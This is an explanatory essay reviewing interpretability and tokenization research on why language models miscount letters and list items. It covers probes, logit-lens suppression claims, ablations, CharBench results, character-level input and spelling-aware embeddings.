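The probes also skip step 2. The model has to work out which letter the prompt asks about, but the probe for r is trained only on questions about r. A harder test would train one probe on questions about twenty letters and check whether it gives the right count on questions about the other six. Datta and colleagues did not run such a test.

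The scores are harder to interpret for two reasons. For a rare letter such as q, probably too few words contain two or more, so its probe only has to distinguish zero from one. The researchers also didn't correct for word length, although most of the result would remain after a correction as small as the one in Sato and Sasano's tests on embeddings. The probes show that a lot of information about letters reaches the end of the word, but not that the model has counted the letters.

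### Suppression or a default guess

Datta and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that turn a right answer into a wrong one. They measured the model's preference for the right answer with a difference in scores, or logits:

Δ = *L*(correct) − ½ [*L*(*a*) + *L*(*b*)]

Here *L* is a token's score, and *a* and *b* are the two most probable wrong answers. A positive Δ means that the right answer scores above the average of these two. To measure suppression, they used a difference in probabilities:

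Δₚ = *P*(the answer the model gave) − *P*(correct)

A made-up example shows how the two measures behave. Suppose the right answer is 3, the model ends up answering "1", and the final MLP adds 3 to the score for "1" and changes nothing else. If only these three answers compete, the numbers are:

| | Score for "1" | Score for "2" | Score for "3" | Δ | Δₚ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final MLP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.21 − 0.58 = −0.36 |
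| After the final MLP | 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73 |

The MLP only raised the score of a default answer, although both measures indicate that it suppressed the right answer, "3". The probability of "3" did fall from 58% to 11%, but "3" still scores one point more than "2", as it did before the MLP.

Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly, and followed Δₚ from layer to layer. It rose in the last two layers. They attributed the rise to these components, in percentage points of probability:

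| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | about 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the final layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| MLP in the final layer | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The paper also says that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of the default answer by about 30%. That is well above the 17 points in the table for the two parts of that layer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

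Δₚ has to rise at some point on these prompts. In early layers, the logit lens usually gives words higher probabilities than digits, so the right and wrong answers both have probabilities close to zero, and so Δₚ is close to zero too. If the model then answers wrongly, its answer is more probable than the right one, so Δₚ must end up positive. To show that late layers work against right answers in particular, the researchers would need to compare these prompts with ones that the model answered correctly.

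The made-up example may be close to what happens in Qwen2.5-3B. A model that answers "1" for almost every word is wrong whenever the right answer is 2 or 3. Any component that raises the probability of "1" will then look as if it suppresses the right answer. On words that contain the letter once, the same component would seem to help. If late layers specifically suppressed the right answer, they would also lower "3" relative to "2" for "strawberry", but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Datta and colleagues also describe the late layers as amplifying simple answer strategies, which fits their data better than "negative circuit", their term for the components that lower the right answer's probability.

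Their activation patching doesn't settle the matter. They used pairs of prompts, such as counting the a's in "apple" and then in "ada", and measured what share of the first run's preference for the right answer the copy restored in the second:

restored share = (Δ after patching − Δ without it) / (Δ in the first run − Δ without it)

In the middle and later layers, information moved from the word and the letter towards the end of the prompt. No attention layer had a strong or consistent effect, and the typical restored share was below 5%. In one attention head of Qwen2.5-3B, the copy made the right answer less likely, with a restored share of about −10 to −15%. The paper presents this as further evidence of suppression in the final layer, but it places the head in layer 32 of 36. The patching experiments also used only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer in the first run. The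 suppression was measured on wrong answers, so the two experiments cover different situations.

### Counting words, where spelling plays no part

If the trouble is in the later steps, it should also appear in counting tasks that don't involve letters. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small assistant models a list repeating "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Each "apple" is a single token, so the task doesn't require spelling.

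| Model | Ten "apple"s, with spaces | Ten "apple"s, with commas | Nine "apple"s and one "banana", with spaces | Ten different words, with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Three of the models failed to count ten "apple"s separated by spaces, and tokenization can't be the reason. The wrong answer often stayed the same as the list got longer. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for every list tested from 8 to 15 words. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when the words were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead. A possible explanation is that models use separators as a shortcut for keeping count of items, as Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms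 in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*.

Venkatesh's explanation is similar to that of Datta and colleagues. Linear probes could recover the count from almost every layer of the failing models, and in Llama-3.2-1B they explained more than 99% of the variation in the count from the first layer onwards. In a logit lens analysis, an MLP at about 85 to 93% of the network's depth wrote the fixed wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count.

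The probe evidence comes from 13 prompts that repeat the word "apple" 3 to 15 times. Each extra "apple" also makes the list one item longer and moves the last token one position later, so a probe that reads the list's length or the last token's position would do as well as one that reads the number of "apple"s. Lists of the same length with different numbers of "apple"s would distinguish these explanations, but Venkatesh trained the probes only on lists of one repeated word and lists of different words.

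Qwen2.5-3B correctly counts ten "apple"s, but it also answers "10" when one of the ten words is "banana". It answers "1" when the list contains a single "apple" and "0" when there are none, so it doesn't always report the list's length. Still, a right answer on a list of identical words is weak evidence that the model counted that word.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind. They asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items a list contains, so here the right answer is the list's length. Many mistakes followed a pattern. For example, Qwen2.5-32B was always right on lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, where it tended to answer "12".

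When the models were wrong, a linear probe at the answer position still recovered the true length 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. When the models were right, the probe recovered it 94 to nearly 100% of the time. The true length is therefore still encoded on most wrong answers. But the probe's similar accuracy in both cases would also be expected if the model's answer depended little on the information the probe uses.

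The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-32B with lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. On average it predicted about 10 for all of them, and it was never right. The vectors therefore don't contain a running total that keeps growing in one direction. When the researchers left only one length out of the training data, the probe identified it more than 70% of the time for lengths 11 to 14, so nearby lengths do have related representations.

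### Removing the layer blamed for the error

If an MLP overwrites a correct count, removing its output should bring the count back. Venkatesh tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by setting the output of the layer 14 MLP to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, he also replaced the output of the layer 26 MLP with its average across prompts that list different words.

| Number of "apple"s | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, MLP output zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP output averaged |
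|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the smaller model, the ablation never corrected a wrong answer. It made the one correct answer wrong and changed "8" to "16" on the two longest lists. It had no effect on ten "apple"s, the paper's main case. The logit lens helps explain why the ablation corrected nothing. Just before this MLP, the highest-scoring number was 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 words, and for most of those lists the MLP replaced one wrong number with another.

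The larger model gives the account more support. Before the MLP, its highest-scoring number for ten "apple"s was 10, and afterwards it was 14, so in this case the layer replaced a right answer. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average over lists of different words, the model's answers increased with the length of the list. They were right for 8, 9 and 11 "apple"s and off by one for the others. But the model answers "11" to a list of ten different words, so the average may have pushed some answers towards that number. When Venkatesh set the output to zero instead, the answer was right only for eight "apple"s.

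Ait Hou and colleagues tested a stronger version of the idea in larger models. They multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which halves its contribution and reverses its direction. This corrected 20 to 25% of the mistakes on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. Late MLPs clearly affect these answers, but they seem to contribute to right answers as well as wrong ones, since reversing a component that only blocked the right answer would not do so much damage.

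### Whether the output can read the count

A count might also be present in the residual stream without affecting the output at all. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that this is what happens in Pythia, Mistral and Qwen3 models. If the direction *c* that encodes the count is at right angles to a digit's unembedding row *u*, then adding any amount *t* of it to the final vector *x* has no effect on the digit's score:

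(*x* + *t* *c*) · *u* = *x* · *u* + *t* (*c* · *u*) = *x* · *u*

Garcia found that the count directions were almost at right angles to the rows for number tokens. The cosine was at most 0.032 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction), which is about what random directions would give. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, also traces failures on single-digit counts to this last stage.

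If the digit rows barely respond to the count, the right answer may never have been ahead, and no suppressor is needed to explain the error. One of Garcia's measurements supports this for Qwen3-8B. When the model had to count animals in a paragraph, the logit lens favoured the right number on 41.6% of prompts at its best layer and on 38.6% at the output, so the layers in between lowered accuracy by only three percentage points.

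Garcia's results on letter counting in Qwen3-8B also differ from those of Datta and colleagues. When only the digits 1 to 9 were considered as answers, the model was right 49.3% of the time, while a probe at the answer position was right 96.8% of the time. At least in this newer model, most of the information needed for the answer seems to reach the end of the prompt.

Garcia then retrained only the nine unembedding rows for those digits. Accuracy on letter counting rose to 98.0% when the model could choose only among digits, and was 57.7% in a version where it could choose from the whole vocabulary. But each retrained row is a linear classifier applied to the model's final vector, so this result shows again that a trained probe can recover the count. When the model with retrained rows generated text freely on the animal task, it got none of the answers right.

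Small trained changes to the attention weights worked better, reaching 83.1% accuracy in free generation on a mix of counting and addition tasks. This suggests that part of the problem comes before the output, in how attention gathers and moves information. But this training included counting tasks, so the model may have learned to do something it didn't do before.

These experiments support the claim that the models contain enough information for a trained classifier to work out the count. That is a weaker claim than "the model knows the count but doesn't say it", a natural summary that suggests a parallel with models that conceal knowledge. The failing models may not have finished steps 2 and 3, and their answers may come mostly from a default.

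### Whether larger models do better

Datta and colleagues found the same defaults and late-layer pattern in their 7- to 9-billion-parameter models as in the smaller ones. They conclude that the failure is structural and that scale doesn't remove it. They add that even GPT-4 needed help, such as step-by-step reasoning, to count letters.

Datta and colleagues' data support this only up to nine billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger systems may behave differently. GPT-4o's high score on short words, mentioned earlier, suggests that they do, since it is far from what a default guess would produce. Qwen3-8B, which is in the same size range as their larger models, reached 49.3% without any intervention when choosing among nine digits, while their models stayed near a third with only three possible answers. The two test sets differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but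 it shows that the pattern isn't fixed for models of this size.

In the tasks without letters, larger models within a family also do better. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces, while the 3B and 7B versions succeed. On Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of common words, accuracy in the same family rose from 58% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 32 billion and 86% at 72 billion. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 reached only 45%, so training affects accuracy as well as size does.

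Scaling up a model may not reliably fix letter counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies that identify explicit reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, as what makes models count letters reliably. This leaves open the possibility that scale helps somewhat.

### A character count that works

Language models can track characters very well in some situations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To break lines in the right places, the model has to keep count of the characters in the current line, even though it receives only tokens.

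The model keeps count by adding up the lengths of the tokens along the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the running total as a position on a low-dimensional curve, so that neighbouring totals have similar vectors. Different sparse autoencoder features are active for different ranges of the total. The researchers compare these features to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

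Attention heads then "twist" the curve. A simplified version on a circle shows how this can help. Suppose a line already contains *n* characters and can hold *k*. Put these two numbers on the circle at the angles *n*θ and *k*θ, and rotate the first by another *r*θ. The similarity between the two vectors is then

cos((*n* + *r* − *k*) θ)

As long as the numbers don't go all the way round the circle, this is largest when *k* − *n* = *r*, so a peak means that exactly *r* characters are left. On a line that holds 80 characters and already has 74, a rotation of six steps gives the strongest response. The model could then compare the space left with the length of the next word without writing a number.

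This shows that adding up a property of tokens across a text is not beyond a language model. Counting the Rs in a word differs from tracking line length in several ways, which may explain why it is harder:

| | Tracking line length | Counting a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from each token | its length | how often it contains one particular letter |
| Depends on the question | no | yes |
| Output | a line break or another word | a digit |

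Line breaking therefore avoids step 2 and the part of step 5 that requires a digit. Text with fixed line widths also gives a model constant practice at counting, because an accurate count helps it predict each line break. Explicit questions about the letters in a word are probably much rarer. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of this work on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks, either.

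### Counting in smaller steps

Addition is awkward for attention because attention computes weighted averages. The three tokens in "strawberry" contain 0, 1 and 2 Rs, which average to 1. To get the total of 3, the model must also account for the number of tokens. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows this for sequences of zeros and ones. Without information about position, the output of the first attention layer depends on the ratio of zeros to ones, not on how many there are.

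A model can get around this by including a token that appears only once, such as the one that marks the start of the text. If it attends equally to that token and to each of *n* copies of "apple", the copies receive a share of *n*/(*n* + 1). Larger counts are harder to tell apart because the share rises from 0.50 to 0.67 between one copy and two, but only from 0.909 to 0.917 between ten and eleven.

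Models can also spread counting over several layers. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that lower layers encode small counts and larger counts appear in higher layers. It also reports that an item's place in the count can be extracted from its vector and transferred to another context. This is causal evidence that models use some kind of internal count when the items are separate tokens.

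Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, argue that the number of layers limits how high such a count can go before it becomes imprecise. To get around this, they divide a long list into parts small enough for the model to count. Using causal methods, they found that the model stores each part's count in the vector at the part's last item, and that particular attention heads carry these counts to the intermediate steps the model writes down. A final step adds them up. With a list of 30 items, for instance, the model could count three groups of ten and then add 10 + 10 + 10.

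This limit can explain errors on long lists, but it hardly explains a wrong count of the three Rs in "strawberry". For a single word, writing out the letters helps instead by completing step 1. If the model also numbers the matches, it writes down the running total.

Numbering the items greatly improves accuracy in the list task. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models number the items before answering, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B answered correctly about 98 to 100% of the time. OLMo 2-32B scored 30% on lists of common words when asked directly, but with numbering it scored 97% on lists of odd length and 100% on lists of even length.

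*Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes one possible explanation, the "construction hypothesis", that written reasoning creates a count the model doesn't have when it answers directly. The enumeration results fit this hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that already had an internal total and couldn't output it. In both cases, once the model has numbered every item, it can copy the last number from its own text.

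## Whether tokenization is the cause of letter failures

The usual explanation of the strawberry error blames the tokenizer. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A model receives token numbers, which don't show the letters inside the tokens.
2. Whatever the input doesn't show is unavailable to the model.
3. A model can't count letters it has no information about, so it guesses and often gets the count wrong.

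*StringLLM* (2024), a study of how models process strings, similarly argues that tokens "do not include sufficient character-level information" and that the rest of the model can't make up for the loss.

Token numbers don't show which letters a token contains, but models learn a good deal about spelling in training. Tokenization could still cause miscounts by making letters harder to learn or use.

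Testing this means changing the tokenization and checking whether errors become rarer. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, puts this as a difference:

Δ = average error with the ordinary input − average error after the change

A positive Δ shows that the change helps, but Boman warns that the changed stage may not be the only root cause, because changing an early stage alters everything after it.

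Tokenization can also cause letter failures both during training, by limiting what a model can learn about letters, and when a user asks a question, by determining the input the model receives. Giving a trained model single characters changes only that input, so if it doesn't help, tokenization during training may still be the cause.

### A table of letter counts would be enough

Boman also proves that exact counting doesn't require separate letters. If a text consists of the tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₙ joined together, and #ₐ stands for the number of times the letter *a* occurs, then

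#ₐ(*z*₁*z*₂…*z*ₙ) = #ₐ(*z*₁) + #ₐ(*z*₂) + … + #ₐ(*z*ₙ)

Each occurrence of a letter is inside exactly one token, so adding up the tokens' counts neither misses an occurrence nor counts one twice. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store every token's letter counts in a table. For the letter r in "strawberry", the table gives the right answer however the tokenizer splits the word:

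| Tokens | Rs in each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| " strawberry" | 3 | 3 |
| "st", "raw", "berry" | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| "str", "aw", "berry" | 1, 0, 2 | 3 |

With 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table has 5.2 million entries, most of them zero. That is small next to the billions of parameters in a modern model.

This refutes the claim that a model can't count letters because it receives tokens. But it doesn't show that training produces such a table, or that a model with one can look up the right entries and add them in a single run, and Boman reports no experiments.

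A model needs more than this table to answer questions about position. "Raw" and "war" have the same letter counts, but "raw" starts with r and "war" ends with it. To locate an r, a model needs the letter's place within its token and the lengths of all earlier tokens. If "strawberry" is split into "st", "raw" and "berry", the first r is at position 2 + 0 = 2 and the last is at 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, counting from zero. A long token also has more places where the letter could be. If tokenization makes letters hard to use, it should therefore hurt performance more on position questions than on counts.

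### What CharBench found

CharBench, Uzan and Pinter's benchmark and the source of the GPT-4o counting score given at the start, includes both kinds of question. Its 175,000 strings are spread evenly over lengths from four to ten characters. The models were instructed to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first.

| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
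| How often does this letter occur? | 77.34% | 89.45% |
| How many different letters are there? | 47.96% | 65.51% |
| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.64% | 64.65% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.37% | 63.14% |

The scores of these older models show the expected gap. The famous strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four types.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated the correlation between correct answers and various properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which accuracy falls as the property increases.

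| Property | Question | Average correlation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | Count | −0.048 | 0.009 |
| Length of the word | Count | −0.209 | −0.099 |
| True count | Count | −0.307 | −0.340 |
| Length of the token with the letter | First position | −0.230 | −0.245 |
| Length of the token with the letter | Last position | −0.148 | −0.259 |

For counting, the number of tokens in the word hardly matters, and the number of times the letter occurs matters most. Of all the properties tested, the length of the token that contains the letter correlates most strongly with GPT-4o's answers about position. Word length has a weaker correlation with GPT-4o's position errors (−0.136 and −0.180), even though long tokens tend to come from long words, which are harder anyway. In several weaker models, the position of the letter matters more than the length of its token.

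These correlations can't show that tokenization has no effect on counting. Suppose a model would count correctly 98% of the time if it received single letters, and that grouping letters into tokens lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points however the tokenizer splits the word. The model would then score 88% on words of one, two or three tokens. The correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens would be zero, even though tokenization would cause ten of the twelve points of error.

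CharBench can't detect a loss of this kind because every model it tests uses a subword tokenizer. The number of tokens may also have two effects that cancel out. When a tokenizer splits a ten-letter word into more tokens, each token is shorter and perhaps easier to spell, but the model has more partial counts to add. The benchmark shows only that the exact split matters little for counting.

### The earlier disagreement

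The same problem affects an earlier study that concluded that tokenization is not the cause. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues asked eight models to count how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o made at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters did so in 63 to 74%.

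Fu and colleagues found that errors correlated most strongly with the number of letter repetitions in a word, at 0.45 to 0.72 depending on the model. The correlation with the number of tokens was only 0.14 to 0.30. This is still higher than in CharBench, probably because CharBench limits and balances word length, while in Fu and colleagues' sample longer words also have more tokens.

They also compared letters that occur twice in one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, which they take as a sign that tokenization isn't the main problem. But in both cases the model receives whole tokens rather than separate letters, so the comparison only tests whether the distribution of letters across tokens matters. It can't show whether putting letters inside tokens causes the errors. A model that answers "1" by default would also do equally badly in both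 cases.

Their result on frequency is better evidence. A model has more chances to learn the spelling of a common token than a rare one, so if poor knowledge of spelling caused most of the errors, common tokens should be much easier. But the correlation between token frequency and errors was only −0.08 to −0.15, and for word frequency it was close to zero. The models also rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. They seem to know fairly well which letters a word contains, though they may not know that "berry" contains two Rs.

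In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) compared tasks on letters with the same tasks on whole words. GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B were right 51 to 63% of the time when counting letters and 91 to 98% when counting words. The gap was just as large for replacement, which involves no counting. The models' F-scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.77 when replacing every occurrence of one letter with another, and were all above 0.98 when replacing words.

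These results fit the idea that models handle whole tokens better than their parts. They could also reflect more practice with words, because training text contains far more examples of rearranging and rewriting words than of editing letters. The only letter task the models did well was making anagrams, with 88 to 93% accuracy, and Shin and Kaneko suspect that the web contains plenty of those. The models also had trouble inserting or deleting *words* at a given position, scoring between 0.53 and 0.70, so Shin and Kaneko accept that some of the trouble may have a deeper cause than tokenization.

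### Giving the model separate letters

An intervention can avoid the limits of these comparisons. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, generated random strings made from two letters, such as "aababaa", and wrote each string in four ways. An unbroken string usually becomes tokens of two to four letters. When spaces or commas separate the letters, the tokenizer often merges a separator and a letter into one token, such as " a". Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas between them, gives every letter its own token.

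The table shows how often GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly when it answered directly and when it was told to write down a running count.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
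| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the shorter strings, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy by about 21 points when the model answered directly. Having the model write a running count raised it by about 16 points when the letters stayed merged into larger tokens. Doing both raised it by 67 points, far more than the two gains added together. Both tokenization and the way the model counts therefore affect accuracy. With separate letters but no running count, the model was still wrong half the time on short strings and 92% of the time on long ones.

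The running count even made the model slightly worse on long unbroken strings. If a model doesn't know how many a's are in the token "abaa", it adds the wrong number at that step, and the mistake carries through to the end. All the errors that Zhang and colleagues examined on unbroken strings were undercounts, as one would expect if the model misses letters inside tokens.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results. When it kept a running count on strings of 30 to 40 letters, its accuracy rose from 50.6% with unbroken strings to 91.4% with commas. Its accuracy was slightly lower with quotation marks, at 87.3%, perhaps because the extra tokens made its written count much longer.

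Some letters remained harder to count even when each had its own token. In Zhang and colleagues' random strings, GPT-4o mini counted z's better than e's and b's better than a's, although the letters in each pair occur equally often on average. Fu and colleagues also found more errors on common letters, but repetition could explain their result, since an e is more likely than a z to occur several times in a word. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tokens for common letters carry other meanings that interfere with counting, as "a" does because it is also a word. A lack of access to the letters can't explain the difference.

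### Why separate letters don't help with words

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, came to the opposite conclusion, that tokenization doesn't cause the failures. They asked models questions about 500 English words, such as how often a letter occurs. GPT-4o answered that question correctly 82.4% of the time, and eight open models ranged from 27.2% to 60.8%. Xu and Ma then inserted dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, or bypassed the tokenizer and fed the word to the model as single-character tokens. The models did about as well as before, or worse.

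The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues used random strings, which become tokens such as "abaa" whose spelling a model has had little reason to learn. Xu and Ma used real words, whose tokens models can often spell, so separating the letters adds less new information. Zhang and colleagues also got their largest gain when the model wrote down a running count, and separating the letters helps little if a model can't add up its matches.

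Xu and Ma's test also covers only the moment of the question. Their models had spent their whole training on ordinary tokens, and a word made of single-character tokens is an unusual input for them. *Broken Tokens?* measured how much such input harms general performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports these results:

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Change with single characters |
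|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.7% | −7.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2% | −24.0 points |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 59.5% | −29.1 points |

Character input can help a model with letters and still lower its score, because the model interprets the question's key word less accurately. It is also unreliable for glitch tokens, repairing only about half of the failures.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models cope with text split into single characters. They gave three models questions in this form and compared the models' internal vectors with the embeddings of ordinary tokens. At the best layer, 51 to 97% of the original tokens were among the five closest matches at some position in the text. The models seem to put the words back together from their letters.

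To test whether the models use these rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's direction from the vectors at its characters. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction started in early layers but hardly changed when it started in late ones. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in early layers also reduced both word recovery and accuracy. These results are causal evidence that the models rely on the words as well as the letters.

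Word recovery doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more words than Qwen2.5-7B, but lost 31 to 36 points with character input, while Qwen lost 2 to 9.

The finding does weaken another of Xu and Ma's arguments. To test whether models lack training on letters, Xu and Ma gave them film reviews written as separate characters. The models were only slightly worse at judging whether a review was positive than they were with normal text, and still did much better than guessing. Xu and Ma took this as a sign of strong character-level reasoning. But if the models rebuild the words first, they can judge the review without reasoning about letters.

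Yang and colleagues tested general knowledge and common sense, not letter counting. Word recovery, in which a model rebuilds a word from its characters, shows that giving a model characters doesn't make it process text one character at a time. The ten characters of "strawberry" are still in the model's context after it rebuilds the word, so word recovery doesn't show that the model loses them.

### Spelling the word out and writing code

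Asking the model to reason in writing works much better for real words. In Xu and Ma's tests, this brought GPT-4o close to 100% on all four tasks, with the same tokenizer and question. The open models also improved. Xu and Ma conclude that models have the necessary knowledge and only need to reason before they answer.

That conclusion is fair, but tokenization could still be a cause. When a model writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", it adds the letters to its context in much smaller tokens, often one letter each. It also gets extra steps to count. Because written reasoning changes both the tokens and the counting, its success doesn't show which of the two caused the original failure.

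Spelling alone isn't always enough. In the opening example from *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, the model had spelled the word and no longer had to recover letters from a token, but it then wrote that it could see one R and answered "two".

Boman suggests separating these effects by comparing a direct answer with answers that follow a correct spelling, a slightly corrupted spelling, or irrelevant text of the same length. If the correct spelling helped and the irrelevant text didn't, the letters would matter and not just the extra tokens. If the corrupted spelling led to a wrong count that matched its altered letters, the model would have to be using the written letters to count.

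Models can avoid most of the problem by writing a program. Xu and Ma found that models trained for programming solved the counting tasks perfectly when told to write Python, but not when they answered in ordinary language. The program receives characters and does the counting, so the model only has to copy the word correctly and choose the right operation. This is a good solution for users, but it is weak evidence of what the model can work out without a program.

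### Changing what the model learns

Training can improve letter counting without a new tokenizer. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter-counting examples with written reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But the skill didn't carry over to similar tasks. The same model's accuracy at counting how many different letters a word contains fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

*StringLLM* reports a similar gain for models that solve string tasks by writing programs. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B improved by about 43 points on average over three sets of strings, while its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Although the paper emphasizes tokenization, its results also show how much training can improve performance without changing the tokenizer.

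Neither result shows what a model would learn if it received spelling information from the start. Rabe, Clymo and Dong tested this in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. They kept the tokenizer and added each token's spelling to its embedding:

*e*(token) = ½ [ *t* + (1/α) (*R*₁*b*₁ + *R*₂*b*₂ + … ) ]

Here *t* is the usual learned vector for the token, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are learned vectors for its first 16 bytes, which for English text are its letters. α keeps the two parts at a similar size. *R* rotates each letter's vector by an amount that depends on the letter's position in the token.

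Without the rotations, the spelling part of "berry" would be proportional to

*b* + *e* + 2*r* + *y*

which is the row for "berry" in Boman's table of letter counts, written as a vector. The rotations turn the two r's by different amounts, so that the sum also contains information about their order.

Rabe and colleagues trained a model of about 900 million parameters with these embeddings and another without them, on the same text in the same order. They tested both on words of four to ten letters, with three examples in the prompt.

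| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The closest thing to a controlled test compares two models with the same tokens, data and size, only one of which has spelling information. That model's counting accuracy was more than double the other's, so missing spelling information accounts for some of the errors. On the strawberry question, the ordinary model answered "2" and the model with spelling information answered "3", though that is a single prompt.

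The new model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" might have beaten both scores, depending on which letters the test asked about. On the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards; they had the letters but hadn't learned what to do with them. Better embeddings also might not fix errors that arise in the last layers, where *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* locates much of the failure.

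Both models are tiny by current standards, and their training was short. Larger models learn much more about spelling from ordinary text, so they may have less to gain. Rabe and colleagues increased the model size from about 40 to 800 million parameters and found that the benefit for general text prediction stayed fairly constant, equal to about 8% less computation. They did not report letter scores for the smaller sizes.

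*The Strawberry Problem* (2025), by Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, is about how letter knowledge develops during training. It is cited in *Bolmo* (2025), a paper on byte-level models. The subtitle refers to the "emergence" of character-level understanding in tokenized models. If such understanding emerges with training, the tokenizer doesn't set a permanent limit, but it can still affect how much training a model needs. Rabe and colleagues similarly argue that tokenization makes learning to spell less efficient, because a model has to learn the spelling again for every version of a word in its vocabulary.

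The most radical change is to remove the fixed tokenizer. Gwern's *‘LM tokenization’ directory* lists many attempts, including *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), which groups bytes into patches, and H-Nets (2025), which learn to divide text into chunks. Rabe and colleagues say that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones trained on the same data, but that plain versions need far more computation to run because their inputs are much longer. Grouping the bytes is meant to reduce that computation.

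A byte-level model receives every letter, so it would be a good test of the popular argument that tokenization causes letter failures. A fair comparison would use a token-based model with the same training data and a similar amount of computation, and have both models answer without written reasoning. If tokenization were the whole cause, the byte-level model should make almost no counting errors. Zhang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it would do so well, since GPT-4o mini failed on most of their long strings even when the letters were separated, although it had been trained on tokens. A model that groups bytes into larger units also has to carry information about the letters through those units, which brings back part of the original difficulty.

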